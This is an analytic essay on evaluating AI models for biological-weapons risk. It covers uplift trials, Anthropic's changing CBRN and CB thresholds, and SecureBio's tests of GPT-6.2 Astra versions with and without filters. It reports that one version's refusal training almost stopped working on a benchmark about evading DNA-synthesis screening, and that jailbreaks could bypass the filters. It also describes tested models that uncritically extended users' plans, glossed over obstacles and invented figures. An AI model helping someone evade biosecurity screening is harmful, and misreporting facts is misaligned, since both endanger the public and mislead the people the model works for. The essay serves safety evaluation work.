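The notebooks show that people chose wrongly but not why, so Rodriguez and colleagues also read the participants' conversations with the models. They found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Hong and colleagues had already reported in the original paper that models often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. They also reported that people with models sent in their first requests sooner than the internet arm but got them right at a similar rate. Yet that paper's coding made the bad advice look almost harmless.

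### How far the recount goes

The 41% figure is uncertain. With only 29 people, a standard 95% interval runs from about 26% to 59%. These 29 were also the people who had chosen correctly, so they may have been more careful or more able than the rest. If so, they were probably better at bench work too. If all 31 of the others would have failed even with a sound plan, the hands-on success rate among the 60 would be 12/60, or 20%. This is why Rodriguez and colleagues say only that the rate could be as high as 41%. Even then, 41% is the maximum only if the people who planned badly were no better at bench work than those who planned well, which seems likely but which nobody has tested.

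Judging people by their last attempt can also misclassify a manual failure as a planning failure. Someone who used the right pieces but failed at the bench might conclude that the pieces were wrong and switch to others, and the recount would then leave them out of the count. This can push the success rate up, because successful participants must have used the right pieces and so can't be left out in this way. The rule can also push the rate down, because it counts people who found the right combination in the final week and had little time to make it work.

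The recount doesn't change the comparison between the arms. In the model arm, 12 of 77 people completed the cloning task, compared with 14 of 76 in the internet arm. Random assignment makes the arms comparable as long as everyone stays in the count. If an analyst keeps only the participants with a workable plan, they are selecting on something that happened after assignment, and the remaining groups may differ in ability as well as in access to models.

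The recoded figures describe the model arm, and it is unclear whether Rodriguez and colleagues recoded the internet arm in the same way. If about half of the internet arm also used the wrong pieces, the choice was hard and the models were no worse than a search engine. If few of them did, the models misled people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Both explanations fit the final numbers, but they have different implications for how much a better model would help.

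### The dispute over tacit knowledge

Before the recount, people disagreed about why the models hadn't helped. Some thought the result confirmed the importance of tacit knowledge, which people gain through practice and find hard to write down. Others thought the models of mid-2025 weren't good enough, in which case inexperience will offer less protection as models improve. That protection may last much longer if tacit knowledge is the obstacle.

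Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, object that "tacit knowledge" covers very different things. Some is expert judgement that someone could write down but usually hasn't, some is muscle memory, and some is shared by a team. They also rank laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. A beginner can learn pipetting or sterile technique in days with supervision and in weeks without it, but diagnosing an undocumented failure takes years of experience. In their view, the simplest path to misuse needs only basic skills, so governments shouldn't rely on inexperience to keep people safe.

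As evidence, they cite the 131,500 biology degrees that US institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a yearly competition to engineer living things. Most of these people have teachers and equipment, so the numbers show that ordinary people can learn the skills, but not that they can do so alone.

The trial is more relevant here because its participants had no teacher. Of the participants who had only the internet, 78% passed the pipetting task and 55% completed cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and judging by eye whether cells are healthy. This supports Jia and colleagues on the basic skills. The virus production results are harder to reconcile with their view, because only 12% of the internet arm and 18% of the model arm succeeded. Participants in both arms named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Hong and colleagues think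 watching someone do a procedure may teach these skills better than text does.

The recount weakens the argument from tacit knowledge but doesn't refute it. Of the 29 people with a workable plan, 17 still failed, most likely because they lacked manual skill or the time to acquire it. But a lack of manual skill no longer seems to have stopped nearly everyone. SecureBio has a position in this dispute, and Nelly Mak is an author of both the recount and the article against the tacit-knowledge barrier. The recount is still worth taking seriously because its rule is clear and seems better than the original one, but it would be useful for someone else to code the notebooks from both arms without knowing which arm each came from.

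### A repeat with newer models

Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and handle poorly written prompts much better. The second improvement may matter more for beginners, who often don't know what to ask or which details to include. The researchers conclude that a future trial could find more uplift.

If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a sound plan and then succeeded at the recounted rate of 41%, about 25 of them would have completed cloning instead of 12. Those 25 would be 32% of the model arm, compared with 18% of the internet arm. That would be a substantial gain on one task, but this rough estimate relies on the generous assumption that the people who planned badly were as good at the bench as those who planned well.

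The effect on the main measure would be smaller. Only 14 people in the model arm produced the virus, so no more than 18% could have completed all three core tasks, however well they did at cloning. Active Site supplied the DNA for virus production, so bad advice about cloning cannot explain the failures at that task. Better models might help with virus production too, but the cloning recount is no evidence that they would.

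Correct advice on a known problem also doesn't mean that a model can guide a beginner through weeks of work. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) gave five recent models the records of real experiments in drug discovery and genomics and asked what the laboratory should do next. The models interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The best, GPT-6 Astra, met 40.8% of the marking criteria. One-sentence hints showed that the models often had the necessary knowledge, but a beginner wouldn't know which hint to give. *LabBench* tested research decisions, though, and Active Site's tasks used established methods, so this weakness may matter less in a repeat of the trial. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* covers more routine work, with 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data, and reports progress and remaining gaps.

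Parry and colleagues found that forecasters who had seen the 2025 result expected little change, with a median forecast for the model arm of 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these forecasts before the recount, when the trial seemed to show that good plans had failed in the lab. Their first forecasts were far too high, and these may be too low. But if a repeat found success rates of 25% with models and 5% without, their median estimate of outbreak risk would rise from 0.3% to 0.7%.

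### Uplift trials as evidence

An uplift trial measures uplift directly, while a question set gives only indirect evidence of it. The trial also gives a baseline for how beginners perform, which experts had argued about for years. One of the trial's co-authors drew lessons from it for METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, and considers it valuable both for the baseline and because the results surprised forecasters.

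Such trials are slow. A team of four worked on this one for more than a year, and developers released four new frontier models while it was running. A company usually has days or a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release. The trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test, but the co-author regards skilled staff as scarcer than money. The co-author proposes running trials about twice a year to check whether people are still interpreting the cheaper tests correctly. Developers would go on using the cheaper tests for each release and tighten safeguards if a later trial found a problem. This would not work for a developer that has published a model's weights for anyone to download, because it could no longer tighten the safeguards.

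A trial can also underestimate what a model makes possible, because its result depends on the participants as well as the model. In this one, 40% of the model arm never uploaded an image, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped. People outside a trial may have months to learn how to use a model, and other companies may build tools around it. But participants who used models more were not clearly more successful, so more practice might not have changed much. Active Site also provided a laboratory and materials, which made the work easier than it would be for an attacker, so it is unclear whether the trial underestimated or overestimated what an attacker could do with a model.

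The trial also tested only one threat model, a beginner working alone. The co-author who wrote for METR thinks trials with teams of experts are essential, since a model might help them design something new. Such trials would be much harder to run, because experts are difficult to recruit and there is no established protocol for judging a new design.

Finally, comparison groups that don't use AI are getting harder to find. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that avoids this problem by randomly assigning people to an older or a newer model. Participants spent up to eight hours making a piece of AI training software run faster. Those with Claude Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the performance that those with Claude Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. A biological trial could use the same design, but it would measure only what the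 newer model added, and a developer would still need to know how much the older one had already helped.

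## Anthropic's biological-weapons thresholds, 2025 to 2026

Anthropic had to assess Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, before Active Site began its trial. The company released the model with stronger safeguards than any earlier Claude model had because it could not rule out that Opus 4 had reached a capability threshold for weapons. Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released the same day, had the ordinary safeguards.

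Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) set a threshold called CBRN-3, where CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. A model reached the threshold if it could "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it.

Some of the evidence came from an uplift trial. Participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had the internet, while others also had Opus 4 or Sonnet 4 with the safeguards removed. Graders marked the plans against a rubric covering the main steps. Anthropic's system card for the two models gives these averages:

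| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | 1 |
| Internet and Sonnet 4 | 42% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

Anthropic estimated that an uplift of 2.8 times or less would keep the risk acceptable, and that an uplift of five times or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's uplift was below 2.8 times, but Anthropic thought it was too close to that figure to rule out that the model had reached the threshold.

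That caution was sensible, because the ratio is very uncertain. The control group averaged 25%, plus or minus 13 points. If the true average was 38%, Opus 4's 63% was about 1.7 times as high, and if it was 12%, more than five times. The upper limit of five times also made little sense for this trial, because it would have required a score of 125% when the maximum was 100%.

The trial measured only planning. In Active Site's later trial, most people with a workable plan for cloning still failed to carry out the cloning.

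### Doubt as a trigger

Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic could keep the ordinary safeguards only if it showed that a model was far enough below the threshold, even allowing for foreseeable improvements in the tools and further training that people could add to it. If Anthropic couldn't show this, it had to "act as though" the model had crossed the threshold.

A model could therefore get the stronger safeguards because testers found that it gave significant help, or because they failed to establish that it didn't. Opus 4 got them for the second reason. Saying that a model "has the capability" is a claim about what people can do with it, while saying that Anthropic "cannot rule it out" is partly a claim about Anthropic's evidence. A better test could remove that doubt without any change to the model.

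This distinction is easy to lose. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says in its summary that the model "has CB-1 capabilities" (CB-1 is a later name for the lower threshold). The more cautious "may cross" appears only in the detailed section.

For Opus 4, the decision added filters on dangerous requests and better security against theft of the model by criminals and other non-state attackers. Anthropic had narrowed the security standard on 14 May 2025, eight days before the release, so that it no longer had to defend against sophisticated insiders, according to its public log of changes to the policy (Anthropic, 2026).

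The filters, Anthropic's main protection, also had a large gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that until April 2026 they did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to Anthropic's models and rate the answers, though Anthropic had been treating its models as possibly dangerous for eleven months. Roughly 50,000 people had access. When Anthropic discovered the gap, it had a model search the transcripts, and staff read the 62 high-risk ones that had not come from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. They found no clear misuse.

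### From "significantly help" to "functionally substitute"

The 2025 policy had a second, higher threshold, CBRN-4, for help to states. In February 2026, as part of a wider rewrite, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced both thresholds with one for known chemical and biological weapons and another for novel ones, which Anthropic's system cards call CB-1 and CB-2. Anthropic revised CB-2 again on 26 May.

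| Threshold | In force from | Changed words | A model it would catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN-3 | 2025 | "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds | One that helps a science graduate make any of the four kinds of weapon |
| CBRN-4 | 2025 | "substantially uplift" state programs | One that greatly speeds up a state's work, even on a known weapon |
| CB-1 | February 2026 | "serious potential for catastrophic damages" | One that helps a science graduate make a chemical or biological weapon capable of catastrophe |
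| CB-2, first version | February 2026 | "significantly help threat actors" | One that helps an expert team make a weapon far more damaging than COVID-19 |
| CB-2, revised | May 2026 | "functionally substitute" for scarce expertise | One that lets a well-funded team do without a world-leading specialist |

The lower threshold changed little. Anthropic removed radiological and nuclear weapons from it and added a condition about scale, but has continued to treat its strongest models as exceeding the threshold, as it did with Opus 4.

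The upper threshold changed much more. If a model tripled the speed at which a leading weapons scientist works, CBRN-4 would cover it, because that is substantial uplift to a state program. The February wording would also cover it if the weapon were destructive enough. The May wording might not, because the state would still need the scientist.

Existing models may fall into this gap. The Next Web reports that Anthropic acknowledged in its August 2026 risk report that its models may give significant uplift to the relevant threat actors, but concluded that they don't meet the new threshold. The report covered Claude Mythos 5 and a more capable internal model. Some of these models might have crossed the February threshold, but it's hard to be sure because that threshold also required a weapon far worse than COVID-19. The revision took effect shortly before Mythos 5 came out in June.

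Anthropic said it made the change "to better track the threat model of concern". There is a decent case for it, because almost any competent research assistant gives an expert team some significant help, and a developer can't use a threshold that every strong model crosses to decide which models need more protection. Anthropic may also have been applying a stricter standard already. *CB Threat Models*, an outside summary of its assessments, describes the February version as requiring work at the level of a world-leading expert or top research team, and records that Claude Mythos Preview fell short of it in April.

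Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts that the main scenario is a model substituting for scarce experts, but worries that Anthropic now looks only at that scenario. He also expects Anthropic or its rivals to change a threshold if a model technically crosses it in a way that seems harmless. He thinks they should usually honour the threshold anyway, because the original purpose was to agree in advance on what would happen. But if a model were obviously dangerous and technically below the threshold, he thinks they would act as though it had crossed.

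### How Mythos 5.1 stayed below CB-2

In September 2026 Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 should count as CB-1 but not CB-2. The conclusion about CB-2 relied mostly on people's opinions of the model's work.

Anthropic asked specialists to develop catastrophic scenarios with the model and to rate its help from 0 to 4. A 2 meant that it saved an expert meaningful time, a 3 that it was comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a 4 that it offered rare insights like those of a world-leading expert. The biologists' median was 2. Two of the three chemistry experts gave it a 3 and the third gave it a 0, and no one in either group gave it a 4. The experts also rated the scenarios' feasibility on a separate scale from 0 to 3 and found them largely feasible, though they had guided the model in producing them.

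Three chemists are too few to explain a disagreement that large. One of them may have asked harder questions, or been worse at using the model. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but notes that fewer than ten experts may have produced much of the evidence for it. The reviewers are also concerned that Anthropic disclosed no independent check of its biological and chemical findings, although it had given outsiders a version of the model to test for other risks.

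Anthropic also ran an exercise that was closer to the new wording. With Frontier Design Group, it set up five teams, each made up of a PhD biologist and someone skilled at using language models. The teams had 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. The biologist was a plant disease specialist in two teams and a general microbiologist in the other three. If the model could replace specialist knowledge, the teams without a specialist should do about as well as the teams with one.

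The specialist teams scored slightly higher overall than the general teams, but the graders could not reliably tell which reports came from specialists. The best general team beat one specialist team on every measure. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model. Frontier Design Group concluded that the general teams had largely overcome their lack of expertise in this scenario, and Anthropic agreed.

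This is weaker evidence for CB-2 than it first appears, because the threshold concerns a handful of world-leading specialists, and an ordinary specialist in plant disease may be much easier to match. The specialists also noticed things the model missed, such as a trade-off between resistance genes that act on connected pathways. Every team had the model, so the exercise couldn't show how well general biologists would have done without it. With only five teams, one unusually good group could change the result.

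Mythos 5.1 did better on the automated tests. In one, it had to predict from a small set of measurements how well different RNA sequences performed, then design better ones. Since 2018, the biotechnology company Dyno Therapeutics had given the same challenge to 57 people from the top of the US job market for machine learning in biology. Mythos 5.1 exceeded the 75th percentile of this group on design and the 90th on prediction, and one of its eight prediction attempts beat the best human score. It also passed Anthropic's benchmark on a second test, predicting whether altered virus shells would assemble.

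Anthropic had described both tests beforehand as "necessary but insufficient" signs of the ability to design new biological sequences. A poor score would therefore have been evidence that the model was below CB-2, but passing the published benchmarks had no automatic consequence. The outside reviewers suspect that the RNA test understates the model's ability, because they estimate that the human participants had between two and ten times as many resources as the model.

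Anthropic based its decision on weaknesses in the model that it calls "disqualifying". The model rarely produced ideas that reviewers considered new. It extended a user's plan instead of challenging it, and gave reassurances about practical obstacles until someone objected. It sometimes misreported the findings of published studies. It presented guesses as firm figures in its protocols, and some of its calculations were wrong by a factor of ten or more.

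These faults matter especially for judging whether the model can replace a specialist, because it hasn't done so if a team still needs one to notice its mistakes. Users who already knew the subject caught the errors, while those who didn't carried them into the next step.

Mowshowitz questions part of this reasoning in comments on the similar case Anthropic had made for Mythos 5. The objection is that a team with good strategic judgment might lack one piece of technical knowledge, and a single conversation could get it past that obstacle. This seems a fair point, since the team in the CB-2 threat model has money and trained staff. But it is a better argument against the old "significantly help" wording than against the new wording, because a team that supplies its own judgment is still using scarce expertise.

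Most of the experts had used the helpful-only snapshot, and Anthropic suspects that the weaknesses were somewhat worse there than in the final model. Anthropic saw similar weaknesses in the final model, but the suspected difference also made it a little less confident.

Anthropic then gave the model's public version, Claude Fable 5.1, the wider biological safeguards it had introduced with Fable 5. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* explains that sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reached the same conclusion about the thresholds, and Anthropic applied the same safeguards to that model.

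Anthropic applied the CB-1 label because it couldn't exclude the capability, but it withheld the CB-2 label while admitting some uncertainty, and added safeguards anyway. Under the February policy, Anthropic planned to respond to CB-2 by extending existing protections to more uses and advising policymakers on the most worrying routes to a weapon. Since it had already extended the protections, applying the label would probably have changed little for ordinary users.

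### Mythos 5.2 and the days it saved

Anthropic repeated the team exercise in the autumn with two new scenarios, one on viruses that infect bacteria and one on rare earths, with 16 participants in each. Mowshowitz quotes the results from the system card for Mythos 5.2, which came out in November.

Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with an earlier figure of 8.4 days for Opus 5.5. Thirteen participants in the first scenario and 14 in the second thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without Mythos 5.2. But no report had yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the best report overall came from a team with an expert in such viruses.

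Sixteen hours is two working days, so the estimate implies that the model made the work about seven and a half times as fast, up from about four times with Opus 5.5. The figure is rough because the graders were guessing how long the work would have taken, and it may depend on whether they had one person or a team in mind. It's still a striking change between models released less than two months apart. Mowshowitz had written in August that he wouldn't worry much about a modest speed-up, but that he would worry about one of ten times or more, and most of all about people doing things they previously couldn't do at all.

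The feasibility scores are the best reason not to give the time saved too much weight. A team can use a model to produce 15 days' worth of text, references and calculations in an afternoon and still have a plan that wouldn't work. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.2 cited papers only superficially connected to the problem and overestimated the novelty of its small variations on existing work. Anthropic considered the model very good at reviewing literature and analysing data, but poor at judging which technical details mattered.

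However, a score of 3 doesn't show whether the model can substitute for a world-leading specialist unless we know what the specialist would have scored in the same 16 hours. If the specialist would have scored 9, the model is far from replacing one. If the specialist would have scored 4, because nobody can write a workable plan for such a task in two days, the low score reflects the difficulty of the exercise more than the model's ability. It would also help to know how the same teams would score with an older model, as in METR's fixed research task.

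Anthropic again decided that the model had not reached the CB-2 threshold. Mowshowitz thought it unlikely that such a modest improvement had pushed the model past it, but he was less sure that Anthropic would get any warning from the method before a later model crossed it.

### What result would have changed the decision?

Mowshowitz mainly objects that Anthropic gathers a great deal of data and then decides by its general impression. He thinks this has mostly produced good decisions. But if nobody knows what result would have triggered CB-2, outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic judged carefully or chose the convenient answer, and Anthropic can't easily notice when it is reasoning toward the answer that lets it release a model.

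Critics had made much the same complaint in 2025 about the reports of all three leading developers. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat experts on most of the biology tests OpenAI published, but OpenAI did not explain why it still judged the model unable to give beginners meaningful help. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous capabilities in this area, but it reported results only from six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was less capable than Opus 4, which doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

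Anthropic had also warned in the system card for an earlier model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, that one set of biology questions had become too easy for the results to rule out danger. When it used the questions again for the Claude 4 models, it omitted the warning. Critics asked developers to explain how they interpreted each result and what would change their minds. Providing these explanations should take few resources, unlike better elicitation or outside audits.

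In its February 2026 policy, Anthropic responded to the demand for fixed triggers by arguing that AI is changing too fast to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. It therefore asks for a strong argument, based on all the evidence, that the risk is low. Anthropic admits that developers may disagree about what counts as a strong argument, and it thinks third parties should eventually judge.

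Anthropic's own cutoffs support this reply. The expert average on the Virology Capabilities Test would have been far too low as a trigger. The fivefold uplift cutoff in the Opus 4 trial was impossible to reach. If Anthropic had bound itself to the 2.8-fold cutoff, it would have had to treat Opus 4 as safe because its ratio was 2.53, even though the margin of error was much larger than the difference. A cutoff on one weak test can be too high or too low, and a developer that knows which test counts has a reason to improve that score without reducing the risk.

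A developer that relies on judgment can still describe in advance what would change that judgment. Anthropic's list of disqualifying weaknesses comes closest to doing this. If a future model had new ideas, challenged bad plans and stopped inventing figures, the case against CB-2 would largely collapse, and readers could see that it had. But the list isn't fixed. Two of the four weaknesses in the Mythos 5.1 card weren't among those Anthropic had considered disqualifying in Mythos 5. The new ones may well be real, but a developer that can add weaknesses as its models improve can always find a reason to conclude that a model falls short of the threshold.

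*Do AI biorisk thresholds need intermediate warning levels* proposes keeping CB-1 and CB-2 as red lines and adding warning levels between them, based on how far a model reduces particular bottlenecks. This would fit how Anthropic already acts, since it tightened safeguards for Mythos 5 without declaring that the model had reached CB-2. For example, Anthropic could commit to declaring a warning level reached once blind graders find no difference between general teams and leading specialists in two separate exercises, and both kinds of team produce plans the graders consider workable. Anthropic could still overrule the result, but it would have to explain why.

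## GPT-6.2 Astra: one model tested in several configurations

Anthropic's experts had mostly judged Claude Mythos 5.1 from a single helpful-only snapshot. When SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in the autumn of 2026, it could compare several versions that had the same underlying model but different biological safeguards.

One version had the refusal training but no filters on requests and answers. Another, the "railfree" version, had neither, and OpenAI did not release it. Three more had the full safeguards that the public would get.

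SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its first findings four days later. It received updated versions on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November, four days before the release. OpenAI suggested ways to get the best performance from the model, but SecureBio chose its own methods.

### How the versions differed

The versions differed most on Advanced Screening Evasion, a benchmark that tests whether a model can get a dangerous DNA sequence past gene-synthesis companies' checks.

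| Version | Requests refused |
|---|---|
| Railfree | 0% |
| Filters off, first version | 2.1% |
| Filters off, updated version | 100% |
| Full production safeguards (three versions) | 100% |

If SecureBio had tested only the production versions, it would have seen a model that gave no help at all. The railfree version scored 69.8% on the same benchmark, slightly below the 72.8% of its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. (Anthropic has criticised the automatic grader of a similar SecureBio test, so these scores are rough.)

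The 2.1% was the most important finding. Earlier OpenAI models had refused all of these requests even with the filters off. GPT-6.2 Astra's refusal training had almost stopped working on this task, but the filters hid the problem by blocking the requests. An attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to defeat safeguards, and OpenAI may switch the filters off for trusted users. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied the updated version.

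Some answers other than refusals are hard to classify. The model sometimes replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one but still helped with ways to evade screening. SecureBio accepts that this can reduce the direct risk, but points out that the user could apply the same advice to a dangerous sequence.

The choice of version had little effect on scores on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). Four versions scored between about 59% and 62%, again leaving out refused questions. GPT-6.2 Astra did slightly better than GPT-6 Astra on questions about human pathogens, but worse on molecular biology and on highly specialised biology. When asked to rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers about them, the railfree version reached between 78% and 107% of the published performance, depending on the task. SecureBio concluded that the model was highly capable but not a distinct step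 up.

Which version to test depends on the question. The railfree version best indicates what someone could do with a stolen copy, and the production versions best indicate what an ordinary customer would get. Only the version with the filters off shows how much protection would remain if the filters failed.

Removing the safeguards doesn't always produce the highest score, though. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives results for both the ordinary model and a helpful-only version on two advanced biology tests. The ordinary model did better at predicting how mutations change a human protein (0.40 against 0.35), while the helpful-only version did slightly better at predicting which animal cells some bat coronaviruses could enter (0.45 against 0.42). OpenAI used the higher score for the protein test, which is sensible if the aim is to rule out a capability.

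### How a score becomes "High"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two capability levels. High is the ability to amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical is the ability to open up unprecedented new ones. In biology, High concerns a novice trying to make a known pathogen, and Critical concerns an expert trying to make a novel one. The April 2025 version of the framework compares the novice's gain with what people could do using the tools of 2021, so a model can be rated High even if an older chatbot already gave the same help.

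OpenAI does not release a High model until it has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A Critical model also needs safeguards during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group recommends which safeguards are enough, and the company's leadership decides.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's conclusion that GPT-6.2 Astra was High for biological and chemical weapons and Critical for cybersecurity. It was also the first model OpenAI had released that was High for AI self-improvement. In its July 2025 *ChatGPT agent System Card*, OpenAI "decided to treat" a launch as High in biology, much as Anthropic acted as though Opus 4 had crossed its threshold. By November 2026, OpenAI had "determined" that GPT-6.2 Astra met the High level. This is a stronger claim about the model, though the level requires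 the same thing in both cases.

The urgent question before GPT-6.2 Astra's release was whether its safeguards were good enough, and SecureBio's finding about refusals bore directly on it. No specific refusal rate counts as good enough. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, refused 66% of the high-risk prompts in a broader biology set, while the best models refused more than 90%.

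OpenAI's September results for GPT-6 Astra show how test scores count toward the High level. The company sets an "indicative threshold" for each test, a score it treats as evidence of the capability but not proof.

| Test | Indicative threshold | Score | Refusal-adjusted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting (the VCT questions) | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
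| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

GPT-6 Astra missed the threshold for published protocols even after the adjustment, but OpenAI still applied its High safeguards for biology. OpenAI also set its thresholds in different ways. It based the one for the tacit-knowledge test on the answers that experts most often agreed on. For the other tests, it used roughly the score that only the top fifth of individual experts would beat. Anthropic's cutoff on the VCT is the expert average, which is lower than OpenAI's cutoff.

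The tacit-knowledge result depends on how refusals are scored. The test has 60 questions, so the two scores imply that the model answered 38 correctly and refused or avoided 16. Counting those 16 as wrong gives 63.3%, which is below the threshold. OpenAI's adjustment counts them all as right, which gives 90%. SecureBio's method would leave them out, which gives about 86% (38 of 44). Counting refusals as right probably overstates what the model knows, but it's the safest assumption for a developer that wants to rule out a capability.

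The evidence on the Critical level is less settled. GPT-6 Astra fell short on all four of OpenAI's current tests, in which a model predicts the results of biological experiments, most of them unpublished. OpenAI calls it "difficult" to set thresholds for the three newest tests, and based its preliminary figures on internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Nobody has measured how high a model must score before it can usefully help an expert with a new pathogen. Mowshowitz reports that GPT-6.2 Astra made a little net progress on the Critical tests and did slightly worse on the High ones. He doubts that it deserves the Critical label in biology, but he isn't confident.

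### Tests that don't count toward a level

OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has separate sections for evaluations used to assess the High and Critical levels and for "additional informational assessments". OpenAI also labels some of its new biological tests exploratory. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three of these tests.

For Bio-Probe, OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and the model predicts how likely each experiment is to support the hypothesis. In EUREKA-Bench, the model has to invent and build new methods for problems in computational biology, such as predicting protein stability. OpenAI grades the method's novelty separately from the accuracy of its predictions. In the third test, from Sequitur Research, the model works through a simulated project that would take several weeks in a real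 lab. It has to modify the DNA of three harmless organisms, operate instruments, recover from mistakes and interpret the data, with no further guidance once the run starts. OpenAI has not yet decided what result on this test would be concerning.

There are good reasons to try out a test before relying on it. Bio-Probe has only 21 results, so if a model called 14 of them correctly, the 95% interval would run from about 45% to 83%, and the model might only be guessing. The label also lets OpenAI publish early work that it might otherwise not release.

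But a result with this label can't easily count against the developer. Even if GPT-6.2 Astra had completed the entire laboratory project, the test would not have required OpenAI to reconsider the Critical level, though OpenAI could have chosen to.

Some of the tests without thresholds seem closer to the danger than the tests with them. OpenAI held a workshop with 25 scientists and biosecurity leaders to identify the main bottlenecks for its Critical threat model. The list was creative ideation, novel design, wet-lab assistance, operational assistance and laboratory automation. EUREKA-Bench tests something close to creative ideation, and the Sequitur test covers laboratory automation. The four tests with thresholds in September all measured prediction, which is useful for design but is a different skill from inventing a threat or running a laboratory. OpenAI plans to change its methods and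 thresholds as it learns more. In the meantime, it could announce before each exploratory test what result would make it reconsider the level, and set a date by which it will either adopt a threshold or drop the test.

### How much effort is enough

Elicitation matters for GPT-6.2 Astra in biology because OpenAI has concluded that the model is below Critical, and a low score can support that conclusion only if the testers seriously tried to get a high one. Harder testing can't remove the High label from a model that has already reached it.

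Reasoning step by step lets the model work out intermediate results and correct them before it answers. Tools handle tasks it does badly or can't do from memory, such as exact calculation or searching recent papers. In one of OpenAI's Critical tests, the model can run Python code and search the web while it predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble. Scaffolding lets a model keep track of a long task, check its work and try again. Further training on similar tasks can bring out an ability that prompting doesn't. Repeated attempts help when someone can recognise a success. An expert user can ask better questions and notice mistakes.

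Each of these is harder to quantify. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) tried to do so in *Frontier Lag*, using published scores on a benchmark of real software bugs. They started from a strong configuration's score of 80.8% and estimated what share of that performance remains as the configuration gets weaker.

| What gets weaker | Share that remains | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 0.90 | Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4 |
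| Model tier | 0.88 | Claude Opus 4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scaffolding | 0.53 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| Tools | 0.69 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4o |

Multiplying the four shares leaves 29% of the original performance, and Gringras and Salahshoor arrive at about 12% after including their other factors. The model also changed at each step, as the last column shows, so the figures cannot isolate the effect of any technique. Gringras and Salahshoor acknowledge this and warn that the factors interact, so more of one can make up for less of another. Still, small losses compound, and nine factors that each preserve 90% of performance together leave only 39%. To measure what a technique adds, a tester has to keep the model the same, as the Naptime project did with GPT-4 Turbo.

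*Frontier Lag* is mainly an audit of academic papers. Gringras and Salahshoor searched for papers from 2022 to early 2026 and found 18,574 that evaluated language models. They used an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks to compare the models in these papers with the best one available at the time of testing. The median paper was 10.45 points behind, somewhat more than the distance between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5, and the gap was growing by about four points a year.

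The 10.45 figure may be too high, because most papers don't give the date of their tests and Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate it. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score on the index, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record dates may also choose newer models, so the gap for the whole literature could lie between the two figures. Even the smaller gap is a problem when a paper makes claims about AI in general, and Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that about half of the abstracts do.

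Reasoning effort was even harder to check than model age. Of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor read in full, only 21% disclosed whether reasoning was on or off. Readers of the other papers can't tell whether a poor result was due to the model or a setting. Gringras and Salahshoor did not rerun any of the tests, so they don't know how many conclusions would change. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model and its settings.

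Developers test their own newest models, so their results are not outdated, but they can still put too little effort into drawing out what a model can do. In 2024 Anthropic admitted that some of its evaluations had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as prompting the model to reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. These techniques were well known and took little effort, and an attacker could have used them.

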